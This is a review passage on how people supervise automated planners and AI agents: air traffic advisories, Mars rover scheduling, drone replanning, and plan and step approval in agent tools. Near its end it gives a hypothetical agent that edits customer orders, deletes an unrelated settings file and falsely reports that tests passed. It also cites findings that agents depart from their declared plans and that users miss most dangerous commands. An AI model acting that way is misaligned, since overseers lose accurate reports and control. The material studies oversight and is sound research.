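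In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues separately varied whether participants received a recommended vehicle and how much supporting information they saw. Recommendations made decisions faster and more accurate. Extra information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it, even though people without a recommendation seemed to examine the information more closely. The researchers had expected the information to help most without a recommendation, because people would then depend on it. The result counts against the view that a designer can replace advice with better information and leave the decision to the person.

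Transparency has modest effects in such tasks. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* cites an effect on accuracy of 0.43 standard deviations from earlier experiments by the same team and describes it as small to medium. Its own participants were undergraduates. The task also makes rejection unusually easy, because a person who correctly rejects one vehicle has only one other to choose. A controller who rejects a conflict solution still has to find another.

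van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments published up to January 2021, about half of them on military tasks and only two on civil aviation. They found a generally beneficial effect. When people responded to proposals or supervised the software's work, transparency tended to improve performance and situation awareness without adding to mental workload. The benefits in experiments with proposals included both correct acceptances and correct rejections, but results varied with the task and with how designers fitted the information into the display.

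Meta-analyses, which pool the measured effects statistically, are less conclusive. Some link transparency to more accurate use of automation without added time or workload, but one that combined ten experiments did not establish that transparency improves task performance on average.

### When explanation lowers acceptance

In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested personalisation and transparency together with 34 professional controllers in Italy and Sweden. They compared solutions that matched the individual controller's habits, solutions that matched the group's, and solutions that an algorithm had optimised without regard to either. Controllers saw each solution on its own, with a solution-space diagram, or with the diagram and a written explanation that included the intended distance between the aircraft.

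Matching solutions to the controller's habits had no consistent effect on agreement. Controllers in one Swedish scenario agreed more with the personal and group solutions than with the optimised one, but in one Italian scenario they agreed most with the optimised one. The personal solutions may have been poor imitations, since each was based on only six examples and most controllers did not always solve the same conflict the same way.

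The intended separation seems to explain part of the difference. The optimised solutions kept aircraft about 7 nautical miles apart in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden. In the second Italian scenario, controllers who normally left a similar gap mostly kept the optimised separation when they had the full explanation. Those with different habits changed it by a median of 2.6 miles. This result is tentative because each group had only nine controllers and the researchers made many comparisons.

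More explanation had no significant overall effect, and in some cases agreement fell as the display revealed more. Westin and colleagues argue that this isn't a failure, because an explanation should make people less likely to accept a poor solution, and the best solution depends partly on the controller's own preferences. On this view, a designer should judge an explanation by whether it helps the controller make an informed decision, even if that decision is to reject the solution.

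### A defective display or sound judgement?

Designers often treat low acceptance as an interface problem. Zou and colleagues note that few of the many algorithms and tools for controllers have entered service, because controllers did not accept them. They attribute this to software that is hard to understand, omits operational constraints or doesn't fit how controllers think and work.

A display can cause unwarranted distrust of the automation. *Air Traffic Controller use of Interval Management during Terminal Area Metering* (Bone, 2019) describes a system in which pilots follow computed speeds to keep a set interval behind the aircraft ahead. In earlier simulations, some controllers were uncomfortable with how these aircraft moved in relation to their slot markers, circles that show where each aircraft should be according to the schedule. Because the pilot is adjusting to another aircraft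 rather than to the schedule, the aircraft may be well outside its circle even when the pilot is doing what the controller asked. A marker based on the set interval might remove the distrust without any change to the automation.

But only some of the reasons Zou and colleagues give concern the interface. If a planner leaves out an operational constraint, its solution may be bad, and the controller would then be right to reject it. The same applies when a planner lacks the latest intelligence, as Mercado and colleagues' software did in some missions. In such cases, a display that made the plan more persuasive would do harm.

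Acceptance rates can't show which of these two readings is right, because people would reject a lot of advice in either case. As with NASA's speed advisories, researchers would have to compare each rejected solution with what the supervisor did instead. If the rejected solutions would mostly have turned out better, the display or the training needs work, and if they would mostly have turned out worse, the planner needs work. At Shannon, every rejected solution would have kept the aircraft apart, so safety was not the issue. Some rejections may have led to a more efficient route, and others may have taken a few seconds of the controller's time for no benefit, but the acceptance figures don't show how many of each there were.

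## How do supervisors correct a plan, and does the correction help?

A supervisor who dislikes part of a plan can change the next action, move a step, add a constraint, change the planner's goal or correct its data about the world, instead of rejecting the whole plan. Changing one action is quick, but the planner is likely to repeat the error. Changes to constraints or data last longer and affect more of the plan. Experiments have given mixed results on whether such changes help. With one team of unmanned vehicles, the most cooperative operators found up to 50% more targets than the planner did when someone approved everything it proposed. Other operators made the vehicles less effective by replanning too often.

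### One correction at five levels

Suppose a Mars rover must fit four one-hour activities between 10:00 and 13:00 without using more than 200 watts at once. In order of priority, the activities are sending data to an orbiter that passes overhead at 12:00 (150 watts), photographing a cliff (60 watts), drilling a rock (150 watts) and analysing a sample (100 watts). The planner places them in that order, each at the earliest time with enough power.

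The supervisor knows that the cliff is in shadow until 11:00, but the planner's data show it in sunlight all morning. Moving the photograph to 11:00 would put it in the same hour as the drilling and bring the total power to 210 watts, so other activities would have to move too.

| Hour | Original plan | Corrected plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Photograph cliff, analyse sample (160 watts) | Drill rock (150 watts) |
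| 11:00 | Drill rock (150 watts) | Photograph cliff, analyse sample (160 watts) |
| 12:00 | Send data (150 watts) | Send data (150 watts) |

The supervisor can try to make this correction at any of five levels:

| Change | What the planner recomputes | Result | Does the error return at the next replanning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action: hold back the photograph at 10:00 | Nothing | No photograph, because neither later hour has 60 watts to spare | Yes, if the photograph is still on the list |
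| Step: move the photograph to 11:00 | The times of the drilling and the analysis | Corrected plan | Yes, unless the planner preserves the move |
| Constraint: no photograph before 11:00 | The photograph's allowed times, then the schedule | Corrected plan | Not for this photograph, but a second one of the same cliff could go wrong |
| Goal: give the photograph the lowest priority | The whole schedule | Corrected plan, by luck | Yes, if the team cancels the drilling |
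| World model: enter the shadow | The allowed times of everything that needs sunlight on the cliff, then the schedule | Corrected plan | No |

Changing the priority works only because the drilling now takes the 10:00 slot and leaves too little power for the photograph. Without the drilling, the photograph goes back to 10:00 and into the shadow. It also becomes the first activity to lose its slot when power is short.

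Entering the shadow data corrects the cause of the problem, but only works if the planner already has a rule that photographs need sunlight. It is also the riskiest change to get wrong, because an error would move every photograph of the cliff.

### Editing plans for Spirit and Opportunity

NASA's staff made corrections like these every day for Spirit and Opportunity, the two rovers that landed on Mars in January 2004. They used a program called MAPGEN, which its developers, Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, describe in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*. Staff had 19.5 hours to study the latest data from a rover, choose its next observations and prepare its commands. Scientists requested more than the rover could do so that none of its capacity would go to waste. A staff member called the tactical activity planner then built a schedule in MAPGEN and defended it at an approval meeting.

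The staff member could drag an activity to a new time. MAPGEN stopped the activity at the edge of its permitted range and moved any others that depended on it. It also kept activities in the order it had already chosen. For example, if the rover couldn't drive and move its arm at the same time, and the drive came first, dragging the drive later pushed the arm work later too. To reverse the order, the staff member used a "super-move", which suspended the chosen order until the activity was in place.

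When several valid schedules were possible, MAPGEN displayed the closest one it could find to the person's current schedule. This made corrections to individual steps last longer, because the next time the software replanned, it kept each step where the person had put it unless that placement broke a constraint.

MAPGEN could also plan everything automatically, but staff rarely used this option. The automatic plans fitted in nearly as many observations as possible, but they had no intuitive structure, which made them hard to explain at the approval meeting. They also ignored preferences that staff had no way to enter. For example, a scientist could require three images of the atmosphere to be between 30 minutes and six hours apart, but couldn't ask for the widest spacing available.

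Staff preferred to select a few observations at a time and have MAPGEN fit them into the existing plan. Bresina and colleagues say that repeating this led to a plan similar to the fully automatic one, but staff understood the plan as it grew, could adjust it along the way, and had a complete plan ready at almost any time. These are the developers' own observations, and they did not measure whether the edited plans produced better science.

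The developers' clearest lesson was that MAPGEN needed better explanations, especially of why it couldn't do something. It could list a minimal set of conflicting constraints, but during planning the list could have hundreds of entries. Staff found such lists useful when editing constraints, but only the developers used them when building plans. The developers later found ways to shorten typical lists by a factor of ten.

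Staff also wanted to protect part of a plan from changes, or to break a rule temporarily while they rearranged the plan, but MAPGEN allowed neither. Even so, *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* (Bresina, 2007) reports that the mission was still using MAPGEN after more than two years and that lessons from it influenced the planning system for the next rover, Curiosity.

### Why did the scheduler leave something out?

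If a scheduler puts an activity at a bad time, the supervisor can usually see the problem on the timeline and work out which constraint is missing. It is harder to work out why the scheduler left an activity out. In *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020) describe Crosscheck, a tool built for the Perseverance rover to help with this problem.

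Perseverance's scheduler, much like the one in the worked example, places activities in order of priority and never moves one after placing it. A more thorough search would take too long on the rover, where the scheduler runs several thousand times slower than on a typical laptop. The version on Earth uses the same method so that staff can learn how the rover's version will behave.

Crosscheck first reruns the scheduler on shorter versions of the list to find the earliest point at which the missing activity no longer fits. It then looks for the smallest set of constraints that rules the activity out, testing each one alone, then pairs, then groups of three. In realistic plans, the set has never had more than three constraints. Crosscheck checks power, energy and heating separately. If the power limit is the problem, the supervisor can click on a time and see what is using power then, with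 the largest draw first. In one example, the two largest draws are from heaters that the scheduler had added by itself for the wheels and the arm.

In the worked example, suppose the rover can't drill before 11:00 either. The photograph has higher priority and takes the 11:00 slot, which leaves too little power for the drilling. The 12:00 slot is full, so the scheduler leaves the drilling out. Crosscheck would find that the drilling fits alongside the data transmission but not once the photograph is in the plan. The supervisor can then see that moving the sample analysis won't help, because the scheduler places it later. Giving the drilling priority over the photograph won't help either, because the scheduler would leave out the photograph instead. The supervisor has to drop one of the two or change when it happens or how much power it uses.

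Agrawal and colleagues tested Crosscheck every week with the staff who would use it. Staff could usually tell from its notes what to change, although some of the terms were unfamiliar and new users would need training. The paper gives no figures for how often they were right.

Perseverance now does some of this scheduling itself. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that a software update delivered in late 2023 has raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10%. Chien, Francis and Gaines write in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (2026) that the onboard planner wastes less time and energy because it makes scheduling decisions on the spot. Curiosity's activities had taken 28% less time on average than planners had predicted, so there was plenty of unused time to reclaim.

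When a Mars rover plans onboard, nobody on Earth can stop its next action or approve each new schedule, because a signal takes about 20 minutes to reach it. Staff have to correct its plans by changing the constraints, priorities and data it will use when it replans.

### The drives planned with Claude

In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, plan two of the Perseverance rover's drives. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) gives the distances as 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. Claude used orbital images and slope data to find hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, then set waypoints for the rover to follow.

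Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude built the route from ten-metre segments and then revised it. The engineers ran the commands through the simulation they use every day, which models more than 500,000 variables to predict the rover's position and any hazards along the route. This gave them a complete route and its simulated outcome to review.

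The engineers made only minor changes. Anthropic describes one, in a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. The rover's own cameras showed the ripples more clearly, but Claude had not seen those images, so the engineers divided that part of the route more precisely. Sand can trap a rover permanently, as it did Spirit in 2009.

JPL says that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners, which is hard to reconcile with this account. JPL may mean only the orbital images and slope data. Anthropic's version is probably right on this point, because it is more specific and Anthropic admits in it that its own product lacked some information.

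Dividing the route was a step-level correction that fixed one corridor on one drive. Claude could miss similar ripples on the next drive unless the engineers also gave it the ground-level images. Neither account covers how many waypoints the engineers changed or whether the original route would have been safe. The engineers estimate that using Claude will halve the time they spend planning routes.

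### Do human changes improve the plan?

In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues tested the value of human changes to an automated plan in a simulated military mission. One operator supervised three vehicles that searched for and tracked moving targets, and an armed drone that could destroy hostile targets. The software assigned tasks to the vehicles. The operator could add search areas and change which tasks were in the plan, but couldn't give orders to a single vehicle.

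When the software had a better plan, a button lit up and opened a comparison screen. Three shapes represented the current plan, the proposed one and a version that the operator could edit. More colour meant more area searched and more tasks done. The operator could drag a task into the plan, and the software would recalculate. If the vehicles didn't have the time or fuel for the task, the software took it back out.

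The researchers compared operators who changed about 30% of the proposed plans with one person who accepted every plan and never added a search area.

| Measure | Effect of human changes |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more, but no significant gain when prompts came every 120 seconds |
| Targets found | 20% to 50% more |
| Time spent tracking targets | No measurable difference |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

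The software planned its searches only four waypoints ahead, so it tended to miss remote areas, and people could send the vehicles there. Tracking depended on fast, precise calculation, which the software already did well.

These figures are a best case for what people can add. The analysis covers only nine of the 31 operators, those who reviewed new plans when the software prompted them, and these nine performed significantly better than the other 22. The comparison also can't separate the effect of editing plans from the effect of adding search areas.

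*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) reports that operators who ignored the prompts and forced rapid replans of their own increased their workload and made the vehicles less effective. It isn't clear whether a typical operator improved the plan, because there is no comparison between all 31 operators and the obedient operator.

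### How often should people replan?

Cummings and colleagues also found that rapid replanning could overload operators and worsen results. In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) therefore let 29 people choose how often the software prompted them. Each person did three 15-minute sessions, with prompts initially every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. They could set any interval up to six minutes or turn the prompts off.

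People changed the interval in 62% of sessions, but usually kept it fairly close to where it started. Sessions that began at 30 seconds had the fewest targets found and the least tracking time. Those that began at 45 seconds had the most hostile targets destroyed.

The evidence for a 45-second rule is weak. On average, people reviewed plans about equally often whichever interval they started with, and the intervals they chose did not correlate with any measure of performance. The alerts themselves may have distracted people at the 30-second interval, but the experiment didn't test this.

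The best replanning rate also depends on the goal. *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts* (Maere and Clare, 2010) found that more replanning led to more targets destroyed but worse tracking. An operator whose priority is tracking targets should probably replan less often.

Another approach is to prompt people only when a new plan is much better. In the first experiment, the threshold was a predicted improvement of 10%. But the software calculates the improvement from its own objective, so a plan can score 10% higher and still be worse by a standard the objective leaves out.

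### When people could change the objective

In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues let some participants change the planner's objective. Thirty participants, in three groups, supervised the same kind of mission. The first group had a fixed objective. The second could choose one of five priorities at a time, such as covering more area or saving fuel, and the third could choose any combination of them.

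Overall performance did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who could combine priorities rated their own performance and confidence highest. They were also more accurate than the fixed-objective group at reclassifying targets when new intelligence arrived, which suggests they understood the situation better.

When the orders were to find new targets, the single-priority group found more in the first five minutes than the other groups did. But its members changed the objective an average of 28 times per 20-minute mission, compared with 12 times for people who could combine priorities. Three of them destroyed targets when the orders forbade it, and nobody in the other groups did. If the interface had no effect, all three people would still be in the same group about 9% of the time. Clare and colleagues could not tell whether inexperience, poor training or the design was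 responsible.

Being able to change the objective didn't always make people feel in control. One participant who could combine priorities wrote of having to "trick it into doing things".

An earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues, which Clare and colleagues review, suggested that changing the objective could make plans worse. Six people planned drone missions in advance with several interfaces. They were told to maximise the value of the targets and minimise the time, and by those measures the best plans came from an interface that did not let them adjust the objective. Yet they gave their highest ratings to the interface that gave them the most control. Afterwards they said they had also considered other factors, such as how much risk they would accept, so the plans that did worse on the official measures may have been better by their own.

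### What each display lets a supervisor correct

A target display mainly helps a supervisor change the next action. If a wrong wind forecast makes an aircraft drift from its slot marker, the controller can correct its speed but will have to do the same for the next aircraft.

A plan-structure display helps supervisors change steps and constraints. On a timeline of the rover's morning, the supervisor can see that the drilling is in the way at 11:00 and that the analysis could swap places with it. Crosscheck also shows which constraints conflict, so the supervisor knows which ones are worth relaxing.

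A supervisor who sees just an advisory, such as "photograph the cliff now", can only accept, alter or ignore it. If they know the cliff is in shadow, they would sensibly wait an hour, without knowing that the rover will then be short of power.

Supervisors who change the goal also need to see how each change affects the plan. The comparison screen in the unmanned-vehicle experiments was meant to show this. Pilots who set turbulence limits before asking a computer for a route need the same feedback. Supervisors can correct the planner's data only if they know what the data leave out. JPL's engineers could refine the route between the sand ripples because they could compare it with the rover's own photographs.

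## How do people supervise AI agents through their plans?

People can approve an agent's plan before it starts, approve its actions one at a time, or watch it work and interrupt. Editing sometimes fixes a bad plan, but in the largest experiment it also made good ones worse, and people trusted flawed plans as readily as sound ones. Approving each action looks like an even weaker safeguard, since paid testers in an Anthropic test stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands.

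### Four displays for one clean-up job

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to remove duplicate records from a customer database. Each kind of display has a counterpart here.

| Display | What the owner sees | What the owner might catch |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Tests for the finished database: no email address appears twice, and the number of orders is unchanged | The agent stopped early or lost some orders |
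| Plan-structure | An editable list: back up the data, find records that share an email address, merge them, delete the leftovers, run the tests | A missing step, or a bad rule for finding duplicates |
| Constraint | Permission limits: the agent may edit customer records but may not delete orders or send email | Limits that are too loose for the job |
| Directive advisory | "Delete 412 records?" with a button to accept | A surprising number, or the wrong database |

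If some married couples share an email address, the agent merges each couple into one customer, and both tests pass. The tests have the same weakness as a slot marker when the landing order is poor, because a result can perfectly meet a badly chosen goal. The owner could spot the problem in the list of steps, which shows that the agent will match records by email address. The deletion prompt helps much less because the owner doesn't know whether 412 is the right number.

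Unlike the software that gives a controller a speed advisory, the agent carries out its own proposal, so one quick click on the prompt deletes the records. If the owner has turned the prompts off, the agent deletes the records unless the owner stops it.

No study found so far separates the effects of target displays from those of action prompts for AI agents. The available experiments compare ways of editing a plan, or human approval with an automated check, so the evidence below is about plans and prompts.

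### Plan approval and step approval in current products

A person can approve an agent's whole plan before it starts (plan approval) or each action as it comes (step approval). Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, offers both. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a manual mode in which the agent stops before most actions that edit files, reach the network or run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). Users can switch to a plan mode, or to one that accepts file edits automatically. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the actions instead of the user.

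Permission limits apply alongside these modes. Users can write rules that allow certain commands to run without a prompt, and an organisation can require approval for particular tools. One mode never prompts, and Anthropic says it denies any call that would have needed the organisation's required approval.

In March 2026, Claude Code's default was step approval, in which users had to approve every file edit and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic later announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

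Microsoft's Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype that can browse the web and run code, starts work only after the user approves its plan (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025, *Magentic-UI*). It asks a question if the request is unclear, then writes the plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps directly or ask for changes in a message, and approves the plan by pressing "Accept Plan" or typing "accept". After that, the user can pause the agent, change later steps or take over its web browser. The agent also asks separately before high-stakes actions such as a payment.

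This arrangement is meant to catch misunderstandings while they are easy to fix, before the agent has spent an hour acting on them. The user may also know something the agent doesn't. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of an agent buying a charger for a Surface laptop. It might reasonably plan to look on Amazon, while the user knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official one. They also expect that people who have approved a plan can watch its execution less closely, which is safe only if people catch the plan's flaws and the agent then follows the plan. Their own tests of these features used simulated users and qualitative sessions with real ones. Other researchers have measured what happens when people edit agents' plans.

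### Correcting part of a plan or all of it

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested AMBIPOM, a prototype that draws a plan as a graph. Each box is a subtask for a specialised agent, such as one that searches the web or one that does arithmetic, and arrows show which results each subtask needs. Thirteen people from an industrial research lab revised plans that could contain errors, then ran them to answer questions such as how far apart two basketball players were born.

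Each person answered four questions with AMBIPOM and four with a simpler version. In both, they could edit the graph by hand or write a comment that a language model used to revise the whole plan. AMBIPOM also let them select part of the plan and comment on that part alone, or have the model merge or split steps.

| | AMBIPOM | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 63.5% | 71.2% |
| Average time per question | 8.3 minutes | 8.2 minutes |
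| Mental effort of editing the graph, out of 7 | 3.9 | 4.4 |

The extra tools made editing feel easier but did not improve the answers. Participants got 33 of 52 answers right with one version and 37 of 52 with the other, a difference that could easily be chance. Everyone could edit the plans in both versions, so the study can't show whether editing them works better than leaving them alone.

Participants were wary of letting the model revise the whole plan. One compared it to "rolling a dice" and worried that it would wreck parts that already worked. A separate test without participants suggests this fear was mostly misplaced. He and colleagues broke sound plans in 1,150 ways and told a model how to repair each one. Whole-plan revision left at least 97% of the unaffected steps unchanged for every type of repair.

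Selecting only the faulty part for revision prevented any changes to the rest of the plan, but the repairs were worse. On arithmetic problems, the repaired plans gave the right answer 84% of the time after whole-plan revision and 55% after targeted revision. In targeted revision, the model received only the selected part, so its repair could easily fail to fit the rest of the plan. Providing the whole plan while still restricting changes to the selected part raised the figure to 66%. The gap was largest for merging parallel steps (76% against 2%) and almost as large for adding a missing step (86% against 13%). However, the test used precise instructions, which a person may find harder to write for a whole plan than for one part.

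The researchers also noticed that participants checked less as the session went on. Early on, participants looked at intermediate results and recalculated numbers, but later they accepted answers that looked plausible. He and colleagues attribute this to fatigue and contrast it with a rise in trust from 3.6 to 5.5 out of 7. That rise is hard to interpret because participants first rated their trust in information from language models in general, then their trust in AMBIPOM's merging and splitting tools.

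### Repairing a plan halfway through

People can also correct an agent after it has started. In *PLOVER*, Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a system for agents that operate ordinary programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The plan stays visible while the agent works. If the agent picks the wrong menu, the user can edit the remaining steps, type a correction or draw on a screenshot to mark the right place. The planner then proposes a revision for the user to approve. The revision can change only the steps the agent hasn't done yet.

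The researchers chose 38 tasks in web browsers and office programs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed. Plover completed 12 without help. The paper's first author then reran the other 26 and stepped in when something went wrong. This time 23 went better than before, with 17 succeeding completely and 6 in part. The other 3 failed.

Correcting the agent took less than 15 seconds with a typed instruction, less than 20 with a plan edit and less than 30 with a drawing. Each task needed about two corrections, so they took a minute or less per task, not counting the time spent watching for mistakes.

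Venkatesan and colleagues present these results as an upper bound because the person making the corrections had helped design the system. The comparison also doesn't include a group of tasks that the agent retried without help. Plover had already completed 12 tasks on which the earlier attempts had failed, so a second unaided attempt might have succeeded on some of the 26 too.

Two of the three remaining failures began with a bad plan. By the time the author corrected individual steps, the errors had spread too far for small repairs. The researchers suggest that such cases need attention during planning. This is a good argument for reviewing the plan before the agent starts, even if the user can interrupt it later.

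Plover may also limit changes better than AMBIPOM. Its planner keeps the full history of the plan in view but can't alter finished steps, while AMBIPOM's targeted revision hides everything outside the selection. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same tasks.

### Do people notice a bad plan?

In the Plover paper, the first author knew that the agent had already failed each task, and AMBIPOM's participants knew that their job was to revise the plans. But a supervisor usually has to decide whether anything is wrong. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. An agent using the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo handled six simulated everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm and paying a credit card bill. Three of its six plans had flaws.

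The researchers divided people into four groups. One could edit the plan, one could approve or correct each action as it came, one could do both, and one could do neither. The table shows how often the agent finished a task correctly.

| | Agent acts alone | User checks each action |
|---|---|---|
| User can't edit the plan | 54% | 53% |
| User can edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

None of these overall differences was statistically significant, but two tasks show how editing can help or harm. One request was to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The agent could perform only one action per step, and its plan put both transactions in the same step, so it always missed one. Nobody in the groups without editing got the right result, compared with 10% to 13% of those who could edit the plan to split the step. For the alarm task, the original plan was sound, and accuracy was 89% to 95% without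 editing and 75% to 82% with it.

People also had trouble recognising flawed plans. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, an average of 87% trusted the flawed ones to produce a correct result, the same percentage as for the sound ones. Letting people edit didn't make their trust significantly more accurate. The researchers think the plans were convincing because they were neatly numbered and covered most of what the user had asked for.

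The researchers judged trust in a plan against the plan's quality, which doesn't always match the outcome. The credit card plan had flaws, but trusting it was fairly reasonable because the agent still got the payment right 78% of the time when it worked alone. At least 80% of the people who couldn't edit the currency plan trusted it, which was a clear mistake. To catch its flaw, they had to remember from the tutorial that each step could contain only one action.

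Checking each action helped most on a task involving a trip to Japan, where the plan was sound but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Users couldn't have caught this error when approving the plan, because the agent made it later. With the original plan, checking raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, so most users still ended up with the wrong result.

The researchers paid the group that both edited plans and checked actions for 10 minutes beyond the expected 30. Taking part in either stage made the work more demanding and left people less confident about that stage.

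The value of editing also depends on how often plans are flawed. Among people who checked each action, the option to edit raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points on flawed plans and lowered it by 3 on sound ones. At those rates, editing improves overall accuracy only if more than about a quarter of plans are flawed. This threshold is rough because most of the differences behind it were not statistically significant.

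Newer models probably fall well below it. In the AMBIPOM study, He, Kim and colleagues had several models write 200 plans each. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 67 that were faulty or unusable, while the newer GPT-5-mini produced 5. If people go on editing as freely as the participants in *Plan-Then-Execute*, more of their edits will be to plans that were already good, and those edits could spoil them. People working on their own projects may do better, since they know what they want and have more reason to read the plan.

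### Approval fatigue

Prompts for single actions are quicker to answer than a plan, but there are many more of them. People may stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. It reported that users accepted 93% of prompts, and by August 2026 Anthropic reported 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented but only 3% of the individual actions.

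The contrast is weak evidence that people read plans more carefully than individual commands, because approval rates are a poor measure of attention. Users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, and most individual commands are harmless. Suppose an agent asks for approval of 200 commands, two of them harmful. A perfect reviewer would reject only those two and approve 99%. A careless reviewer could approve both harmful commands, reject six harmless ones and still match the average approval rate of 97%.

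Anthropic measured attention directly by having 1,053 paid professional testers use Claude Code in a test environment. At some point in each session, one prompt's text changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The table applies these rates to the example of 200 prompts, two of them harmful, assuming the reviewer has the same chance of catching each harmful prompt, whether or not they catch the other.

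| Share of harmful actions caught | Harmful actions that go ahead, on average | Chance that at least one goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (testers after 50 or more prompts) | 1.90 | more than 99% |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 1.73 | 98% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 75% |
| 89% (auto mode) | 0.22 | 21% |

A reviewer would have to catch about 95% of harmful actions to bring the last figure down to 10%. Reading each of the 200 prompts for 30 seconds would take an hour and 40 minutes, and 198 of them would be harmless. Most people would find it hard to read that carefully the whole time.

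The experiment probably overstates how careless people are with their own work. The testers weren't risking their own projects, and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default.

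In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone further than the user wanted, auto mode missed 17%. Anthropic concedes that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

Many users had already found ways around the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that automatically approved some shell commands. Many of these rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program to run, which is almost the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. Too many prompts can therefore also weaken the permission limits, because loosening a limit is the easiest way to stop the interruptions.

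### From approving to interrupting

People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at Claude Code when step approval was still the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

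Anthropic reads this as a shift from approving everything in advance to watching and stepping in. That may well be right, since someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt. But an interruption isn't always a sign of good supervision. Users interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical information in 32% of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. The data also don't measure how many errors users missed.

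Approving each step becomes less practical as tasks grow. Across other companies' agents built on Claude, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Tasks have since become much longer. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, reported in November 2026 that the best public models could complete tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the limit was about an hour.

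If an agent asked for approval once for every eight minutes of skilled human work, a one-hour task would produce seven or eight prompts, which a careful person could read. A 27-hour task would produce about 200. Plan approval avoids that many prompts, but the plan has to leave out more detail. In a ten-step plan for the 27-hour task, each step would cover nearly three hours of skilled work.

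## Does an agent's displayed plan tell the supervisor what it will do?

A supervisor can't reliably tell from an agent's displayed plan what the agent will do. When researchers had three language models write plans and carry them out, the models completed every step in order in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the task. Agents also take actions that no step mentions, and they report work they haven't done. A plan is a better guide if separate software checks the result of each step.

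### Plans as programs and plans as text

Software computes a slot marker from the schedule that controllers are trying to meet, and radar independently shows where the aircraft is. Agent Mallard, the experimental air traffic planner, would link its plan to its actions even more closely, because Kent and colleagues designed it to issue each planned instruction when the instruction's trigger condition is met. Mallard would simulate the traffic again every few seconds and might change its plan, but it would always act on the current plan.

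An AI agent's plan is text that a language model has written. The plan becomes part of the model's input, along with the request, file contents and any error messages, and the model chooses each action based on all of it. Usually nothing forces the next action to match the plan's next step. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *From Plan to Action* that the plan loses influence as the rest of the input grows.

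Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix an online shop that applies discount codes twice. The agent proposes four steps: write a test that reproduces the bug, correct the calculation, run the existing tests, and delete temporary files. The programmer approves the plan, but the plan can still mislead the programmer in four ways.

| Gap | Example |
|---|---|
| Vague step | "Correct the calculation" could mean editing one line or rewriting the whole checkout |
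| Changed step | The agent finds that the database stores each discount twice, and edits customers' orders instead |
| Side effect | While deleting temporary files, the agent also deletes an old settings file |
| False report | The agent reports that the existing tests passed, but it never ran them |

### How closely do agents follow plans?

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had agents write a plan and then work through the task one action at a time. A rule-based checker compared the actions with the plan. It allowed extra actions between steps, but every step it could score had to appear in the planned order.

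| Task | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) | 27% | 24% | 22% |
| Web tasks (Mind2Web) | 45% | 36% | 28% |
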